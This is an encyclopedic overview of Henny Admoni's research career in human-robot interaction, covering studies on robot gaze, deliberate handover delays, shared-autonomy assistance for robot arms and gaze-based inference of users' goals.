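# Henny Admoni: career and research in human-robot interaction

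## Wesleyan and Yale: how people respond to a robot's gaze, to 2016

Henny Admoni is an associate professor at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where she leads the Human And Robot Partners (HARP) Lab. The lab builds robots that help people and studies how a robot can work out from a person's behaviour what kind of help they need.

Her field is human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. The field's main conference has the same name. When a robot arm reaches for a cup, an HRI researcher is more interested in whether the person across the table can tell which cup it will take than in the problems of vision, planning and grip that an engineer has to solve. People communicate much of what they mean in such situations without words. Admoni and Scassellati note in *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), a review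 of the research on robot gaze, that eye gaze and gestures can reveal what someone has in mind or reinforce what they are saying. HRI researchers call these signals nonverbal behaviour and study them in both people and robots.

Robots that help people fall roughly into two groups. Socially assistive robots help through social contact. Admoni's doctoral thesis, *Nonverbal Communication in Socially Assistive Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), gives the examples of tutors that teach one-to-one, therapy assistants for children with developmental disorders, and coaches that encourage children to eat well. Physically assistive robots, such as an arm that lifts food for someone who cannot, help by moving things. At Yale, Admoni worked mostly on social assistance, and she took up physical assistance afterwards, at Carnegie Mellon. The two groups overlap in practice, since a robot that hands someone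 an object also has to communicate with them, and one of her best-known Yale experiments examined communication during these handovers.

### From journalism to computational cognitive science

Admoni entered Wesleyan University, in Connecticut, planning to major in journalism. A required class was full in her first semester, so she took computer programming instead, according to *Assistant Professor of Robotics Helps Robots Help You* (2017), a profile by Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute from the year she joined its faculty. She had already done research in high school, when she spent a summer in New York University's psychology department working on how people perceive faces.

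With journalism ruled out, she considered psychology and neuroscience, but found it frustrating that "it's hard to say really precise things about what you find". Programming appealed to her because someone who builds a system from the ground up knows exactly what is happening inside it. She decided she could combine these interests and designed her own major, computational cognitive science, around methods for modeling human thought. She stayed at Wesleyan for a fifth year to take a master's degree, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Henny Admoni* lists as being in computer science.

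Robots suit someone with that complaint about psychology. An experimenter can make a robot turn its head at the same speed and by the same angle for every participant, which a human actor can't do exactly, though the participant's own behavior is still just as hard to pin down.

She then went to Yale, where she spent six years in the Social Robotics Lab and earned a doctorate in computer science under Brian Scassellati. She wanted robots that could recognise people's nonverbal behaviour and produce their own, so that people would understand the robots better.

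### Does a robot's gaze move attention by reflex?

People look where other people look. Three-month-old babies already do it, and adults do it even when the other person is only a photograph. Psychologists measure the effect by showing participants a face looking left or right, and shortly afterwards a target on one side. If participants identify the target faster when the face is looking towards it, their attention had already moved there. In a stricter version, the experimenters tell participants to look the opposite way from the face. Their attention still follows the gaze for about the first 500 milliseconds, and psychologists call the shift reflexive because it resists conscious control.

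In their first experiment on the question, Admoni, Bank and colleagues tested whether robots trigger the same reflex (*Robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention*, 2011). They compared a photograph of a human face, a line drawing of a face, an arrow, and two robots, Zeno and Keepon. Zeno looks fairly human, while Keepon is a simple, cartoon-like robot with fixed eyes, so the researchers could also check whether human likeness matters. Participants could read a direction from all five stimuli, but neither robot produced the attention shift that the other three did, and Zeno's more human appearance made no difference.

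The researchers had started from earlier findings that faces set off the reflex and arrows do not, which would make the arrow a natural non-social comparison. But when Admoni and Scassellati (2012) returned to the experiment in *Robot gaze is different from human gaze*, they reported that arrows had also shifted attention. The robots' failure to do so therefore can't be explained by people not seeing them as social beings, since people don't see arrows that way either. In their 2017 review, Admoni and Scassellati nevertheless concluded that people seem to process robots more like arrows than like faces, which is hard to reconcile with the arrow result. It is safer to conclude only that the gaze of these two robots did not move attention automatically, for reasons the experiment leaves open. The review raises the possibility that something about the robots' appearance was responsible.

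Even the narrow conclusion matters for robot tutors, because if the reflex is missing, a designer cannot count on a student's attention following the robot's head. The student has to notice the movement and interpret it. People do respond to robot gaze in many slower, more deliberate ways, and the 2012 paper contrasts this high-level processing with low-level processing such as the reflex.

Admoni examined those slower responses in two further studies at Yale. *Are you looking at me?* (2013), written with Hayes and colleagues, found that people felt more strongly looked at when a robot gave short, frequent glances than when it gave longer, rarer stares. In a 2014 experiment, Admoni, Christopher Datsikas and Scassellati asked people to pick out an object that a robot was describing. People were quicker when the robot also looked at the object. When it looked at the wrong one, they recovered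 fast and did no worse than people who got no gaze cue.

### Holding on for one second too long

Those participants had every reason to look at the robot's face, but people have much less reason to during a handover, because they are watching the hand. Admoni had this problem when she worked with Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, roboticists then at Carnegie Mellon, on HERB, a two-armed home robot. In their early attempts, people watched HERB's hand so closely that they missed its head movements.

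In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014), Admoni, Dragan and colleagues tried to remedy this by having the robot let go late. HERB handed each participant five coloured blocks, one at a time, to sort into a yellow or blue box however they liked. When a force sensor in its hand detected that the person had taken hold, HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes as a suggestion. For half the participants, the hand opened as the head began to turn. For the other half, on the key trials, it opened about a second later, once the head had finished turning.

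Three of the blocks were plain yellow or plain blue. The third block was half yellow and half blue, and the fifth was 70% one colour and 30% the other. For the fifth block, HERB always looked towards the box for the minority colour. The test was designed this way because no obvious sorting rule would put the block there, so a person who did was probably influenced by the robot. Only one of the 14 people who reported no suggestion from HERB put it there.

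Of the 32 participants, 63% put the last block where HERB was looking when there was a delay, compared with 19% when there wasn't. The delay also roughly doubled the time people spent looking at HERB's head, from 24.7 to 50.6 seconds in an encounter lasting a little over two minutes. People who had experienced the delay on the third block were more likely to be watching HERB's head at the right moment on the fourth, even though the hand then opened without any delay.

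The researchers also argued that the delay does more than attract attention. Among the 18 people who said they had understood the head movement as a suggestion, 83% of those in the delay group followed it, compared with 33% of the others. If all 18 had noticed the suggestion, they reasoned, noticing it could not explain the difference. Perhaps people took the delay as a sign that the robot meant something by it.

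The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages represent ten people out of twelve and two out of six. Someone who has watched the robot's head for twice as long as another person may also be surer of what they saw, even if both tick the same box on the questionnaire. The researchers acknowledged that a proper test would have required asking people how purposeful HERB seemed before and after the delay.

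They had also expected eye contact to help. For half of each group, HERB looked at the participant's face, down at the block and back at the face before making its suggestion. For the other half, its head moved just as much, but sideways and downwards, without eye contact. Eye contact made no significant difference to anything they measured. With eight people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. HERB also barely has a face, just a flat platform with two cameras.

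The main result seems reasonably sound, though limited. Participants knew in advance that HERB's head would move and might offer suggestions, which someone cooking at home would not know, and a few people responded to the delay by pulling harder on the block. Still, most work on handovers had aimed to make them smoother, and in this study a small, deliberate delay helped HERB communicate.

### Two models for choosing a gesture

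Admoni learned from the laboratory studies which robot behaviours people respond to, but the studies did not give a robot a way to choose among those behaviours in a new situation. Her thesis offers two models for making that choice, with nearly opposite starting points.

The first model, described in *Data-driven model of nonverbal behavior for socially assistive human-robot interactions* (2014), learns from human teachers. Admoni and Scassellati started with recordings of one person teaching another a board game played on a map. Human annotators label where each person is looking, what their hands are doing and the purpose of the exchange, such as stating a fact, answering a question or pointing out a place on the map. A supervised learning program, which learns from labelled examples, then finds which patterns of behaviour go with which purpose.

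This model is appealing because it can both estimate what an exchange is about from new observations of someone's gaze and gestures, and propose gaze and gestures that suit a given purpose. A robot tutor could use the same data to interpret its student and to decide how to behave.

The model depends on the recordings behind it. A teacher has far more to point at in a map game than in a French pronunciation lesson, so a new subject probably means new recordings and more weeks of labelling. Admoni's own results raise a deeper concern. The model bases the robot's behaviour on human behaviour, but the 2011 experiment suggests that people do not always respond to a robot's gaze as they would to a person's. A robot could copy a good teacher's glances faithfully and still not get the teacher's results. The paper describes the model as preliminary, which seems fair.

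The second model needs no recordings of people at all. It deals with one job, getting a person to understand which object the robot means, and Admoni, Weng and Scassellati (2016) set it out in *Modeling communicative behaviors for object references in human-robot interaction*. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the scene in front of the robot and work out how it looks from where the user is.
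2. Estimate which objects are likely to draw the user's attention. Some draw it from the bottom up, because they stand out visually. Others draw it from the top down, because of what the user is looking for.
3. For each thing the robot could do, such as speaking, looking or pointing, estimate how likely the user is to settle on the right object.
4. Set that likelihood against the cost of the behaviour, and choose the one with the best balance.

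If a table holds one mug and several plates, the words "the mug" are enough and the robot doesn't need to point. With four identical mugs, the words alone leave the user with a one-in-four guess, so looking or pointing becomes worth the effort. The model uses a description of the scene, the user's position and a list of what the robot can do, and doesn't require filming human teachers. Admoni could therefore present it as suitable for robots with quite different bodies.

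The researchers tested the model with 75 people who watched videos and 20 who met the robot in person, and found that it predicted the right behaviours for successful references. The model is weakest at its second step, where a mistake affects every later step. This can happen when one object hides another from the user and the robot has the geometry wrong, or when the user is still thinking about a mug they have just put down, for reasons that a picture of the table can't show. The model is also narrow. It can pick out a mug, but it can't determine when to encourage a struggling student, and unlike the tutoring model, it does not interpret the user's gaze and gestures.

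### When nonverbal behaviour is worth having

The mug example suggests that a look or a gesture should matter little when the task is easy. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) found much the same in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*. Their model of robot behaviour likewise combined bottom-up and top-down features of the scene. Participants had to memorise a series of steps, and the robot either did or did not look and point at the things it was referring to. The researchers made the task harder by adding steps and by interrupting people partway through.

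The robot's looking and pointing had little effect on how much people remembered or how long they took in the easy version of the task. When people had more to memorise or were interrupted, those who had the robot's nonverbal help remembered more accurately and finished sooner than those without it.

This finding helps in interpreting other studies, because an experimenter who tests robot gestures on an easy task may find no benefit and wrongly conclude that gestures never help. It is weaker evidence about gaze in particular, because the robot both looked and pointed, so the improvement can be attributed only to the combination.

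### Three ways to study robot gaze

By the time she finished at Yale, Admoni had studied robot gaze in several ways, and she and Scassellati divided the field along similar lines in their 2017 review. Human-focused research uses the robot as a stimulus to learn about people, as the 2011 reflex experiment did. Design-focused researchers change one feature of a robot's appearance or behaviour to see how the interaction changes, as the handover team did when it delayed the opening of HERB's hand. Technology-focused researchers build the computational tools that generate gaze, and the two thesis models fit best here. Admoni and Scassellati present the categories as overlapping, and the 2016 memorisation study clearly belongs to two of them, because it introduced a model and then tested its effect on people.

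They also warn against carrying results from one robot to another. Some robots can move their eyes separately from their heads, while others can only turn the whole head, so a finding about "robot gaze" may apply only to the robot tested, such as Keepon. They also cite evidence suggesting that infants' responses to a robot's gaze depend on something other than its appearance. In one study, babies followed a robot's gaze only after watching it have a sociable exchange with an adult.

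A later experiment with adults fits that pattern and qualifies the 2011 result. In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* (2018), Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues seated people in the same room as iCub, a humanoid robot. An algorithm located each participant's eyes so that iCub could either make eye contact or avoid it before looking to one side. Its gaze did not predict where the target would appear, yet participants' attention followed it, but only when the robot had made eye contact first. Other laboratories have since recorded attention shifts from robots shown only on a screen, so the 2011 finding does not hold for robots in general. The iCub experiment suggests that Zeno and Keepon may have lacked eye contact with the person before they looked away.

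## Postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon: helping before the goal is certain, to 2017

At Yale, Admoni had studied how robots communicate, but she now wanted to work on manipulation, the part of robotics that deals with grasping and moving things. She became a postdoctoral fellow in Carnegie Mellon's Personal Robotics Lab under its founder, Siddhartha Srinivasa, her co-author on the 2014 handover study. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Henny Admoni Interview*, she says she started there in December 2015, before the May 2016 date on her Yale thesis, and joined the faculty in July 2017.

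She worked mostly with the Assistive Dexterous Arm (ADA), which, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, might one day help people with motor impairments eat. This posed a different problem, because someone steering a robot arm that also moves by itself can't ignore its mistakes the way a student can ignore a robot tutor that misjudges what they need. The person and the robot are both moving the same arm. She remained interested in reading people. In her faculty job talk, *Toward Natural Human-Robot Collaboration*, Admoni (2017) asked how robots can read behaviour that reveals people's "goals, intentions, and difficulties".

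### Why the arm is slow, and why help comes late

A robot hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more, and someone using one to spear a piece of food has to get all six right. An ordinary joystick controls only two of these at a time, so assistive arms have modes, and the user presses a button to switch from one pair to the next. To bring a fork over a plate with its tines facing down, the user has to move, stop, switch, turn, stop and switch again. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews in which owners of such arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

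Direct control of this kind is called teleoperation. In shared autonomy, the person and an autonomous system both act to reach the person's goal, so the robot can take over some of the tedious work. But the robot first needs some idea of what that goal is. Asking the person to describe the goal works poorly when it is a precise spot on a table or the size of a bite, so most systems use intent inference, estimating the goal from behaviour such as joystick movements.

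In the usual approach, called predict-then-act, the system waits until it has predicted one goal with enough confidence, and then helps the user reach it. Javdani and colleagues compared their method with a version of this approach that Anca Dragan and Srinivasa had published in 2013, which blends the user's commands with the robot's. In that version, confidence is zero until the hand comes within a set range of a target, and rises as the hand gets closer.

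In the feeding study, this system assisted only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. With the researchers' new method, people finished positioning the fork in an average of 18.5 seconds. The hardest part was turning the fork to face downwards, which people had to do at the beginning, so the system's help arrived when they could manage well enough alone. One participant commented, "Most of the hard work was done by me."

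Those figures apply to one confidence rule and one arrangement of food. A different rule might have triggered help sooner, but it could not have removed the difficulty, because when several bites lie close together on a plate, a person's first movements look much the same whichever one they want.

### Acting on several goals at once

The alternative relies on the fact that a robot can often help without knowing the goal. If every bite is on the plate, the fork has to approach the plate and face downwards whichever bite the person wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell had developed a method based on this idea in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), before Admoni arrived. She and Stefania Pellegrinelli, of Italy's National Research Council, joined them for the 2017 paper, which added the feeding study and extended the method to people and robots working side by side.

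The researchers treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which each action carries a penalty and changes the state of the world, but the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. It has to act on probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Here, the robot knows where its hand and the objects are, but not what the user's goal is.

The evidence is the user's joystick input. The researchers assume that people move roughly efficiently, so an input is more probable under a goal it serves well than under one it serves badly. Following Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each goal's previous probability by the probability of the latest input under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two bites are equally likely and the user makes a movement that is three times as probable if they want the right-hand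 one. The probability that they want that bite rises to 75%. The calculation uses only the user's inputs. If it also used the robot's own movements, any drift towards a likely goal would count as evidence for that goal and raise its probability without any further evidence from the user.

The robot then chooses the action *a* with the lowest value of

Σ *p*(*g*) × *Q*(*g*, *a*), added up over all possible goals *g*,

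where *p*(*g*) is the probability of a goal and *Q*(*g*, *a*) is the cost of taking the action now and then continuing to that goal in the best possible way.

This formula is an approximation. An exact solution would have to consider everything the robot might learn later and how it should respond, which is not feasible for an arm that moves continuously. Hindsight optimization instead assumes that the robot will learn the true goal after the next step. The robot can then solve an easier problem for each goal separately and average the answers. This estimate of the remaining cost is optimistic, since knowing the goal can only lower it.

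In an invented example of this choice, the robot tries to minimize the distance it travels. Two bites lie 30 cm ahead of the fork, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot can move 10 cm straight ahead or 10 cm directly towards the right bite.

| Move | Left to go, right bite | Left to go, left bite | Average at 50/50 | Average at 90/10 for the right bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
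| Straight ahead | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm | 22.4 cm |
| Towards the right bite | 21.6 cm | 24.4 cm | 23.0 cm | 21.9 cm |

When the two bites are equally likely, moving straight ahead is better, and the robot makes useful progress while a predict-then-act system would still be waiting. Once the right bite is 90% likely, moving towards it is better. If the fork were exactly midway between two equally likely bites, no move would bring it closer to both, and this robot would also have to wait for the user.

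In the experiments, the cost per moment was constant far from a target and shrank to zero close to it. The researchers chose this cost because they had seen people move quickly at first and then slow down to line things up. The robot therefore helped strongly on the way and less near the end, when the user might want to adjust the final position. It could recalculate its help 50 times a second, fast enough to feel responsive.

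Under this approximation, the robot acts as if it will learn the user's goal in a moment, so it has no reason to seek information about that goal, such as by moving to a spot where the user's next push would reveal it. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user constantly supplies information anyway, and because people find it frustrating when a machine keeps questioning them. That seems right for someone holding a joystick, but less so for someone who stops and waits to see what the robot will do.

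### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the grasping study, ten people used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimization and once with predict-then-act. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

Participants did not clearly prefer the new method, however. On a scale from 1 for predict-then-act to 7 for the new method, their average rating was 2.9, closer to the older system but not significantly different from the neutral score of 4. They also felt more in control with predict-then-act. One acknowledged being a little faster with the new method after some practice, but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The movement records help explain why opinions differed. Some of those who liked the new method let the robot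 do most of the work and only corrected its course, while people who preferred the old one often pushed against it.

The 2015 paper had already reported the same pattern of faster grasping and lukewarm ratings. The feeding study was a harder test, with a commercially available assistive arm and a joystick that needed three modes. Each participant tried to position a fork above one of three bites, five times with each of four methods: plain teleoperation, predict-then-act, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself. The robot then speared the food and served it automatically. The researchers recruited 23 people and analysed results from 22.

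With hindsight optimization, people picked up the intended bite more often than with teleoperation or predict-then-act. They also finished sooner, used less joystick input and switched modes less, with eight of the 22 never switching. Predict-then-act did not significantly improve on plain teleoperation in success, time or mode switches. This time, people ranked hindsight optimization above predict-then-act (p = 0.006), perhaps because it spared them the part of the task they disliked most.

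Full autonomy was the fastest of the four, but many people disliked being unable to choose the food. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Full autonomy was also no more successful than hindsight optimization, because users who kept some control could correct small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was. They sometimes had to work against the robot, which kept steering the fork back to the wrong spot.

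All the participants were able-bodied, so the study can't show how well the method works for people who would depend on such an arm. Despite the method's better results, participants did not rank it significantly above plain teleoperation. They also wore eye trackers, but the robot did not use their gaze, which might have provided more evidence about their goals.

In the gift-wrapping study, HERB, the two-armed robot from the handover experiment, stamped four boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The robot tried to work on a box that the person wasn't using, so it weighed the effort of reaching each suitable box against the probability that the person was heading for it. The researchers compared hindsight optimization with a predict-then-act system, which committed to a box once it was 50% sure of the person's choice, and with a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed, random order.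 They recruited 28 people and excluded two who didn't follow the instructions.

| Result | Hindsight optimization | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Average total time | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |

The new method kept the robot out of people's way, but the whole task took longer. Its continual replanning slowed the arm, whereas the other two systems could use a more efficient motion planner once they had picked a box. People spent less time waiting with the new method than with the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62. The paper's abstract also reports less idling than with predict-then-act, but only the difference from the fixed order was significant. Collisions lowered ratings, and once the researchers had accounted for collisions, ratings did not depend on the method.

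Together, the studies make a good case for helping early when the start of a task is the hard part. The case is weaker when the task is easy, as in grasping, or when the robot's speed sets the pace, as in gift-wrapping.

### Do people keep the same goal?

The calculation assumes that users keep the same goal and steer as if the robot were not helping. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues thanked Admoni for advice on an experiment that bears directly on the first assumption, reported in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). They asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table with a joystick-controlled robot arm. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice.

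When the robot inferred people's goals and followed them, only two of 17 people changed bottles in three attempts. In another group, the robot pushed towards the other bottle for as long as the person seemed willing to adapt, and gave way if they insisted. Twelve of the 16 people in this group switched at least once. Their trust in the robot was not significantly lower than that of the people whose robot had followed them.

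The assumption of a fixed goal worked fairly well when the robot only followed the user, as hindsight optimization intends, but failed when the robot had its own preference. Users probably found it easy to switch bottles, since most people don't care much which one they clear first. Someone who wants the marshmallow may resist longer. Javdani and colleagues recognised that a model in which users adapt is more general, but considered it too demanding to compute for continuous movement. The bottle experiment avoided that problem by allowing the arm to move only left, right or forward.

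People can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the robot, and hindsight optimization handles this badly. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, examined the method mathematically and found that the more input a user has already given, the more effort it takes to switch goals. This is because the update rule counts every push towards the cup as evidence for the cup, so a person who then decides on the canteen has to outweigh all those earlier pushes before the robot stops pulling towards the cup.

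The assumption about steering looks even weaker. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, by the same researchers (Aronson and Short, 2024), describes a study outside the laboratory in which people had to pick up a cup while the robot's "assistance" drove the arm away from it. Participants could still reach the cup by correcting for the unwanted movement. A person who pushes left to cancel a robot's drift to the right may want something straight ahead, but a system that ignores its own influence on the user will treat the push as evidence that the person wants something on the left.

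## The HARP Lab: inferring what people want from where they look, 2017–2022

Admoni founded the HARP Lab when she joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute as an assistant professor in 2017. That October, the institute described the lab's aim as creating robots that use cameras, gaze trackers and heart-rate monitors to respond to people's needs and commands. Admoni compared the robots she had in mind to a "way less capable" Rosie, the robot housekeeper in *The Jetsons*.

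The lab began with two lines of work. One continued Admoni's research at Yale on socially assistive robots, which would tutor people or assist in therapy, for example by helping autistic children practise eye contact and facial expressions. The other continued her postdoctoral research on physically assistive robots, which would help people with limited mobility prepare meals and clean the house. She hoped carers would then have more time to talk with their clients "while a robot chops vegetables or picks up the laundry".

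Both depended on reading people's behaviour, and much of the lab's early research was about inferring what people want from where they look while they operate a robot arm.

### Watching the fork and the food

Admoni had proposed using gaze in this way before she had a lab. In *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy*, Admoni and Srinivasa (2016) described how to add gaze to hindsight optimization, the method that lets a robot arm start helping before the user's goal is certain. They suggested using the user's gaze, along with joystick input, to update the probability of each goal, and described a pilot version with a head-mounted eye tracker. People look at an object before they start reaching for it, so gaze might reveal the goal earlier than the joystick does.

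That expectation came from studies of people using their own hands. Someone steering a robot arm also has to watch the arm, which could change where they look. Reuben Aronson, a doctoral student in the lab, led a study to find out, *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (Aronson, Santini and colleagues, 2018). The team asked 24 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food, with the same four kinds of control as in the earlier feeding study. The team used a cheap eye tracker and calibrated it only once per person. After discarding poor recordings, they had 155 trials from 16 people.

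In 76% of trials, people glanced at the food before they first moved the arm, much as they would before reaching by hand. They seldom did so before later movements. Only about one in seven of the one-second periods before a joystick push contained such a glance.

Once the arm was moving, people often glanced at the food to check the alignment when they slid the fork across the plate, but mostly watched the robot when they rotated the fork. In one representative trial, the person looked at the food after a second, moved the fork roughly into place, lowered it while checking the distance, and then spent about 12 seconds turning it without looking at the food.

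In the joystick data, people almost always pushed the stick along one axis, although they could have pushed diagonally to move the arm in two directions at once. Each push therefore showed little about where they wanted the fork to end up, which is another reason gaze might help.

### HARMONIC, a public record of people using the arm

The lab needed more recordings to develop a method for predicting goals, and it made them public so that researchers without a robot arm could use them. For *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded another 24 people, all new to the task, as they used a joystick to place a fork over one of three marshmallows. Each person made 20 attempts, for 480 trials and about five hours of robot control in total.

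The dataset contains video of both eyes, video from a head-mounted camera with the person's point of gaze, the joystick input, and the positions of the robot arm and the marshmallows. It also includes the robot's changing estimate of the person's goal. The forearm muscle sensor worked in only about a fifth of the trials. Only ten people agreed to let the team release external video of them, so for the others the team published the tracked positions of their bodies instead.

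Participants worked with four levels of assistance. The arm's movement was

(1 − *γ*) × the user's command + *γ* × the robot's command,

with *γ* set to 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At 0 the person had full control. At 1 the joystick no longer moved the arm directly, but the robot still used it to infer the goal. Participants named their marshmallow before they started, so anyone testing a prediction method on the data can check its answers.

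### Why a glance is ambiguous

Aronson, Admoni and Nadia Almutlak, who had come to the lab as a summer student, used the dataset for such a test in 2021. They had to deal with how rarely people look at what they want. In HARMONIC, only 16% of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one thing, were on a marshmallow. In about a tenth of the trials they analysed, the person never visibly looked at one, perhaps because they remembered where it was or could see it from the corner of their eye.

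Even when someone is clearly looking at a marshmallow, they may not want it. People also look at things they are trying not to hit, and sometimes their attention wanders. The eye tracker adds errors too, which matter more when the objects are close together.

In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni tried to get round this by using the order of people's fixations, including those on the robot. They labelled each fixation by hand with what the person was looking at, such as the fork or a particular marshmallow, and repeated the label up to three times for longer looks. They then trained a hidden Markov model for each marshmallow. This kind of model assumes a sequence of observations comes from a few unobserved states, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. The researchers calculated how probable a new sequence of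 fixations was under each model and converted the results into probabilities for the three goals.

They compared this method with the joystick-based prediction and with a simple count of how often the person looked at each marshmallow. The test used 64 successful trials in which the robot did not help. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence used | Correct at the end of the trial |
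|---|---|
| Joystick | 53.1% |
| Number of fixations on each marshmallow | 57.8% |
| Order of fixations | 67.1% |
| Order of fixations, tested on people not in the training data | 59.4% |

The order of fixations helped when counting them failed. In one trial, the person looked at both of the wrong marshmallows along the way, and the sequence model identified the right one although the count never did.

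Still, gaze's lead over the joystick was only about nine trials, and it shrank to about four when the model was tested on people outside its training data, as a new user at home would be. Gaze also seemed to identify the goal sooner, but only nine joystick trials qualified for that comparison. The most promising result was that the two methods showed no tendency to fail on the same trials, which suggested that combining them could help.

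### When the joystick can't reveal the goal

Before combining the signals, it helps to know when an earlier prediction would improve the robot's assistance. Aronson and Admoni (2022) worked this out with a simple example in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*. A person steers a dot towards one of two targets, both to the right, one higher than the other. At first, the only useful move is to the right, so the robot can't infer the goal from the joystick input, but it doesn't need to know the goal yet. Near the targets, the person has to push up or down, so the robot can infer the goal just when it needs it.

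Gaze can help only in between, when the robot could already save time by heading diagonally for the right target but the person is still pushing straight ahead.

The researchers proved that the stretch should rarely matter much if people are free to steer roughly as well as possible. They used the usual assumption that the probability of an input *u*, given a goal *g*, is proportional to exp(*Q*(*g*, *u*)). Here *Q* is the value of the input for reaching the goal, so higher is better. The regret of an action is how much value it loses compared with the best one. If there are *n* possible inputs and every wrong one has a regret of at least *R*, the probability that the person gives a wrong input is at most

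(*n* − 1)*e*^(−*R*) / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^(−*R*)).

With five possible inputs, this is about 17% when *R* is 3 and 1% when *R* is 6. The worse a mistake would be, the more likely the person is to push the right way, in which case a robot that follows the evidence will do the right thing. Its expected regret falls towards zero as *R* grows, as long as the worst possible mistake does not also become exponentially worse.

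This result doesn't hold for a joystick with modes, because even a perfect user can control only two of the arm's six movements at a time. The user's best available push may be the same for both goals even when the robot's best movement differs between them. Aronson and Admoni therefore attributed the missing information to the interface and turned to gaze to supply it.

### Two cups, a joystick and an eye tracker

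They designed a task to create this situation. The person had to grasp one of two cups, and the arm started midway between them. People usually began by moving the arm forward and tilting the gripper to face ahead, which they had to do for either cup. The sideways movement depended on which cup they wanted, and so did the roll of the gripper, because the handles pointed in different directions. If the robot inferred the goal early, it could make both of these movements while the person was still making the first ones.

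The system made separate estimates of the goal from the joystick and from gaze. It updated the joystick estimate in the same way as in hindsight optimization. For gaze, it matched each fixation to the nearest cup, robot joint or on-screen mode indicator, and passed the sequence to a hidden Markov model trained on HARMONIC. This version needed only one model, because the system treated each cup in turn as the goal and calculated how well the fixations fitted. On HARMONIC's three marshmallows, the method was right 57.8% of the time. It gave the correct goal an average final probability of 63.2%, with a median of 92%.

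The system combined the two predictions by multiplying their probabilities for each cup and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the joystick gives no information, the gaze prediction stays unchanged. If the two conflict, the result favors the cup with the more confident prediction. For example, if the joystick prediction gives the left cup 75% and the gaze prediction gives the right cup 95%, the right cup gets 0.25 × 0.95 and the left cup gets 0.75 × 0.05, which makes the right cup 86% likely after rescaling. This method is risky with gaze because its prediction can become very confident after one glance.

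The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the 12 participants controlled the arm from home. They received a laptop, a joystick and an eye tracker, and watched the robot in the lab over live video. After four trials without assistance, each person did four with joystick-based prediction, four with gaze-based prediction and four with both. Most seem to have looked around naturally, since eight of the 12 never noticed the robot responding to their gaze.

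The joystick prediction improved gradually over a trial, while the gaze prediction usually stayed at 50% until the first recognised fixation on a cup, then jumped almost to certainty.

Of the 47 trials that used both signals, 21 had a gaze prediction within the first 20 seconds, about as long as the robot took to give the help that suited either cup. Nine had a later prediction and 17 had none. People finished the trials with early predictions faster than the joystick-only trials (p < 0.008) and used the joystick for less of the time (p < 0.02).

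The researchers sorted these trials by what people happened to do, which weakens the comparison, because someone who looks at a cup early may already have a clearer plan and might have been faster anyway. But the record of the arm's movements makes their explanation more convincing. When people looked early, the robot began helping sideways before the 20-second mark, while its forward help was the same in all the trials, as the theory predicted.

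Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick did not significantly improve time, effort or people's ratings. The abstract's conclusion that using the two together "leads to improved assistance" therefore holds only for trials with an early glance. There may have been too few of these trials to affect the average, or bad gaze predictions may have cancelled out the benefit.

Gaze alone was clearly worse, and people took longer with it than with either alternative. In about a third of the trials that used gaze, they never looked at a cup in a way the system could recognise. Worse still, if someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it. The person then had to watch that cup to avoid a collision, and the system counted this as more evidence that they wanted it. One participant compared the experience to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot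 had chosen.

Aronson and Admoni suggested using gaze for a first guess and ignoring it once the joystick distinguishes between goals. That seems sensible, because it would keep the benefit of an early glance and let the person overrule a wrong guess.

### Awards, communication aids and drivers

In April 2020, Admoni's gaze research won her a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, worth $550,000 over five years. Young (2020), in *Admoni Earns NSF CAREER Award*, described it as the foundation's most prestigious award for young faculty. The project set out to test how gaze can reveal when people need help with daily activities and what kind. Admoni planned to develop algorithms that respond to gaze and to evaluate them with people who have upper motor impairments. The cup study covers only part of this plan. It predicted which object people wanted, not whether they were struggling,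 and it did not specifically recruit people with impairments.

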